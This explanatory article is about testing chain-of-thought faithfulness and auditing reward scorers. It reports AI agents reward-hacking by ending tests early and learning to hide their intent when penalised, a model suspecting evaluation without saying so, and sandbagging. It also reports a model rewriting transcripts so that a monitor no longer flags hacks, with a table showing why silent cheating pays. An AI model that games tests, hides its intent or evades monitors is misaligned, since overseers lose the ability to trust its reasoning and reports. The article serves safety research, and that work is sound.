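The hint test checks whether the chain leaves out something that changed the answer. The tester asks a question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to an answer, such as "a professor thinks twelve pens cost 6 dollars". If the model switches to 6, the hint probably caused the switch, so the tester checks whether the chain mentions the hint. A wrong hint works better than a right one, because a model that gives the right answer may have solved the problem without using the hint.

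Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test well known. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only one time in four on average.

Anyone repeating the test has to allow for chance, because a model may change its answer when asked again even without a hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 50 of them, a rate of 25%. If 20 of those switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused about 180, and the corrected rate is 50/180, or 28%.

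Chance matters more if the hint is correct. Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. A model that ignores hints and has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would often meet this definition, because it would fail 60% of the problems it solved with the hint when it tried them once without it. Several attempts with and without the hint make it easier to tell shortcuts from chance.

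The planted-hint test shows that a model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning even when the hint decided its answer. The test can't measure how often models omit decisive influences in normal use, where prompts seldom contain planted answers. If a model does acknowledge the hint, that doesn't prove the rest of its reasoning is faithful.

The strongest reply is that an unfaithful chain can still be informative. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, but it makes a weaker claim about Mythos Preview: if the chain doesn't mention some piece of information, the benefit of writing the chain probably doesn't come from reasoning about that information. The model can copy a hint within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, because copying takes no intermediate steps. A complicated plan needs many steps, and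 the model has to write each one down to build on it.

OpenAI argues that a chain of thought can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 and still be easy to follow for a monitor that already knows this fact. The company therefore aims for monitorability, meaning that a reader of the chain can detect misbehaviour. It considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

This argument covers only misbehaviour that takes sustained reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that examining Mythos Preview's internal workings revealed signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected it was being tested, though it didn't mention this in its chain of thought. A model can form such a suspicion without reasoning at length, and the suspicion could change how it behaves under testing. Anthropic notes that subtle sandbagging (deliberately performing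 below one's ability) also may not take much sequential reasoning.

### Altering the problem

A model may also have memorised an answer or learned to associate it with certain wording. To check for this, the tester first changes a problem's surface details without changing the answer, then changes the substance so that the answer changes too.

| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Three pens cost 2 dollars. What do twelve cost? | 8 |
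| New surface | Three mugs cost 2 euros. What do twelve cost? | 8 |
| New substance | Four pens cost 2 dollars. What do twelve cost? | 6 |

A model that depends on familiar wording will do worse on the version with mugs. A model that has memorised the answer will tend to write 8, the old answer, for the version with four pens, so the tester should count how often the model gives the old answer as well as how often it is wrong. The tester should also read the chains. If a chain correctly reaches 6 but the final answer is 8, the answer didn't come from the chain.

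Wang and colleagues similarly replaced the correct answers leaked in their prompts with wrong ones. The model that had learned to cheat failed because it copied whatever answer the prompt contained. Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure and concluded that their model had lost its reasoning ability while learning the shortcut. Altered versions of the MATH-500 problems would be a much fairer test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than the originals, because the model could complete more than half of the original problems from their opening words.

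The comparison should be paired, with each altered problem set against its own original. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 originals and 140 of the altered versions, a drop of 10 points. If 30 problems went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

√(30 + 10 − 20²/200) / 200 = 3.1 points

A drop of more than three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from harder arithmetic, since seven pens at three for 2 dollars cost 4.67 dollars, which isn't a whole number. Testing the model from before its latest training on the same problems helps to rule this out, because harder arithmetic should lower both versions' scores.

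Passing the test shows that the model's answers depend on the problem, but the written chain may not have affected them. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved nearly all new mazes of two types after training on routes with no chains. A more direct check is to edit the chain, such as by changing "each lot costs 2 dollars" to "each lot costs 3 dollars", and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes from 8 to 12, the model used that line. If it stays at 8, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the line or corrected it to match the question.

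### When the scorer reads the chain

Monitoring a model's chain of thought can work well if nothing in training discourages the model from writing what it is about to do. In 2025 OpenAI trained an agent on partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. The agent found two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. A monitor that read the chain along with the agent's actions and outputs was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. One of the hacks ended the tests early so they appeared to pass. Naru News reports that a monitor caught 60% of these cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the chain.

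OpenAI trained another agent with a penalty whenever the monitor found bad intentions in its written reasoning. The agent still cheated, though less often, and stopped writing about it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that such training may improve performance in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI advises against applying strong optimisation pressure to the written reasoning of leading models.

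Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time, a cheating attempt always passes, and getting caught cancels the whole reward.

| What the agent does | Average reward if the monitor relies on stated intentions | Average reward if it also catches 60% of silent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats silently | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Silent cheating earns the highest reward in both columns. Honesty would earn more only if the monitor could catch more than 80% of silent cheats from the actions, and a monitor that good would hardly need the chain of thought. Lowering the penalty doesn't help, because any penalty for writing about the cheat favours leaving it out.

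In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published the joint statement *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They described readable chains of thought as a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how training decisions affect those chains.

### Chains exposed by mistake

Two of those companies have since found that some of their scorers had accidentally been given access to the chains. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the chains to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

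Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as the third such incident at the company. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training, and unclear priorities had left Opus 4's chains of thought open to scoring. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% leak, since the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

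Smaller leaks are easier to miss. The thezvi blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes revised estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026. The last column below applies the same calculation to these estimates.

| Model | Episodes with exposed chains | Chance that 100 random checks include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
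| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the April one, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Thezvi treats all the figures as lower bounds because Anthropic repeatedly believed it had solved the problem and then found more leaks. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check that doesn't require anyone to read samples. The check changes the chain of thought, keeps the rest of the episode the same, and tests whether the reward changes.

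The exposure's effect on the models is harder to establish. Anthropic said in April that it didn't know whether the leak had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without detection, Mythos Preview's success rate in transcripts with long chains had risen from about 0% to 3.8%. By August, according to thezvi, the company believed that the leaks had made Mythos Preview's chains substantially harder to monitor, although it saw no evidence that they had become less faithful. OpenAI regards models' limited ability to control their chains as reassuring for safety, so even a small rise in that ability matters.

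After building a system to detect when chains of thought are graded during training, OpenAI found that it had accidentally done this itself. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the company's checks. The affected judge had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Showing the judge the chains of thought made no measurable difference to its scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found the measure unaffected.

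Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that little harm was done, but explains what these checks could miss. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 in every million episodes overall (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake), and the judge marked down only those, the average scores would hardly change. But the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI also tested how much scoring it takes to change certain features of a chain of thought, nearly always with more affected samples than the released models had. Rare statements about bad intentions might respond to training differently from those features. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the leak suppressed such statements.

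Preventing leaks doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. Redwood notes that rewarding a model's visible output can also change its private reasoning, and that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's text may learn to leave out the same kinds of things. Anthropic acknowledges this second effect, since Mythos Preview trained on transcripts from older models whose predecessors had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their chains of thought. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such indirect pressure has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents have.

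### Whether to score the steps

All this counts against step scorers, although they can catch lucky guesses and gave better results than whole-solution scores in *Math-Shepherd*. OpenAI's experiment penalised stated intentions to cheat, so it doesn't show that scoring algebra has the same effect. But any scorer that reads the chain rewards the policy for reasoning that looks right, whether or not the policy used that reasoning to reach its answer.

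Zhang and colleagues found that leading reward models don't reliably distinguish faithful reasoning from shortcuts. They tested two models on a balanced mixture of faithful and shortcut responses, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. Among the responses the reward models accepted, the share with correct answers exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code. The researchers think a model justifying a leaked answer often writes more fluently than one still working it out. Attaching a warning to responses that had failed the early-confidence test narrowed the gap.

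That repair is risky in training, since a policy could then earn more reward by appearing undecided for longer. Anthropic's tests of its own training monitor give an idea of how well a policy might learn to evade a check. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of the caught hacks. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor and considers the second test unrealistically hard, but a policy rewarded for passing the monitor would get far more than 50 tries.

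Scoring the chain of thought gives the model more detailed feedback but makes the chain less trustworthy as evidence about the model, so a developer has to choose between the two uses. For an agent with access to important systems, the evidence probably matters more. Where people need correct working, as in a proof, the developer can leave the private chain unscored, have the model write a separate solution, and score the steps of that solution. This still puts some pressure on the chain, but much less directly.

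### An audit that people can afford

None of these tests measures how often the scorer itself is wrong. People don't have to grade every output to find out. They can attack the scorer before training and then check a random sample of what it accepts:

1. Before training, give the scorer blank answers, stock phrases, wrong answers in a confident tone, and correct answers with one important fact changed. Repair the scorer if it accepts any type repeatedly, because the policy may learn to produce that type.
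2. After a round of training, draw outputs at random from those that the scorer accepted. Have experts grade them without seeing the scorer's verdicts.
3. Add the false accepts to the test set, repair the scorer, and repeat both steps after the next round.

Confident wrong answers belong on the list because they can get past several defences at once. Anthropic's training monitor failed to reliably catch some reward hacks, including a wrong answer stated so confidently that a judge accepted it.

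Suppose the experts check 300 accepted outputs and find no errors. If a share p of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The rate of false accepts is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A quick approximation for any clean sample of n outputs is 3/n. It takes 59 clean checks to put the rate below 5%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. Each error the experts find raises the limit:

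| False accepts found in 300 checks | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The sample must be random. Experts may also want to examine outputs with unusual wording or a very early commitment to the answer, but those results should be counted separately because they are a poor guide to the average. It also helps to mix in a few rejected outputs, so that graders can't assume everything they see passed and the developer learns how often the scorer rejects good work.

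Experts also miss errors, and the developer can measure how often by planting answers with known mistakes among the 300. If the experts miss a fifth of the planted mistakes, the limit rises from about 1% to 1.25%.

The result applies only to that model and that mix of tasks. If 30 of the 300 outputs were answers to geometry problems, the limit for geometry alone is 9.5%. Harder tasks raise the share of lucky guesses, and they can also raise the error rate even if the scorer stays the same.

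Training changes the policy, so an old audit is weak evidence about a new round. In the rubric experiments, for example, the weak judge's mistakes became more common among the policy's new credits during training. Repeating the audit also gives a bad scorer more chances to pass by luck. If the true error rate were 1% in each of ten rounds, the chance that at least one sample of 300 contained no errors would be about 40%, so a single error-free sample after several bad rounds shouldn't count for much.

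The cost of expert checks depends on the subject. At ten minutes per output, 300 checks take 50 hours, or $20,000 at the $400 an hour that recruiters were advertising for attorneys. This cost doesn't depend on how many outputs the scorer has graded. Exposing a seriously faulty scorer costs much less. If 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong, experts need only ten checks on average to find the first wrong one.
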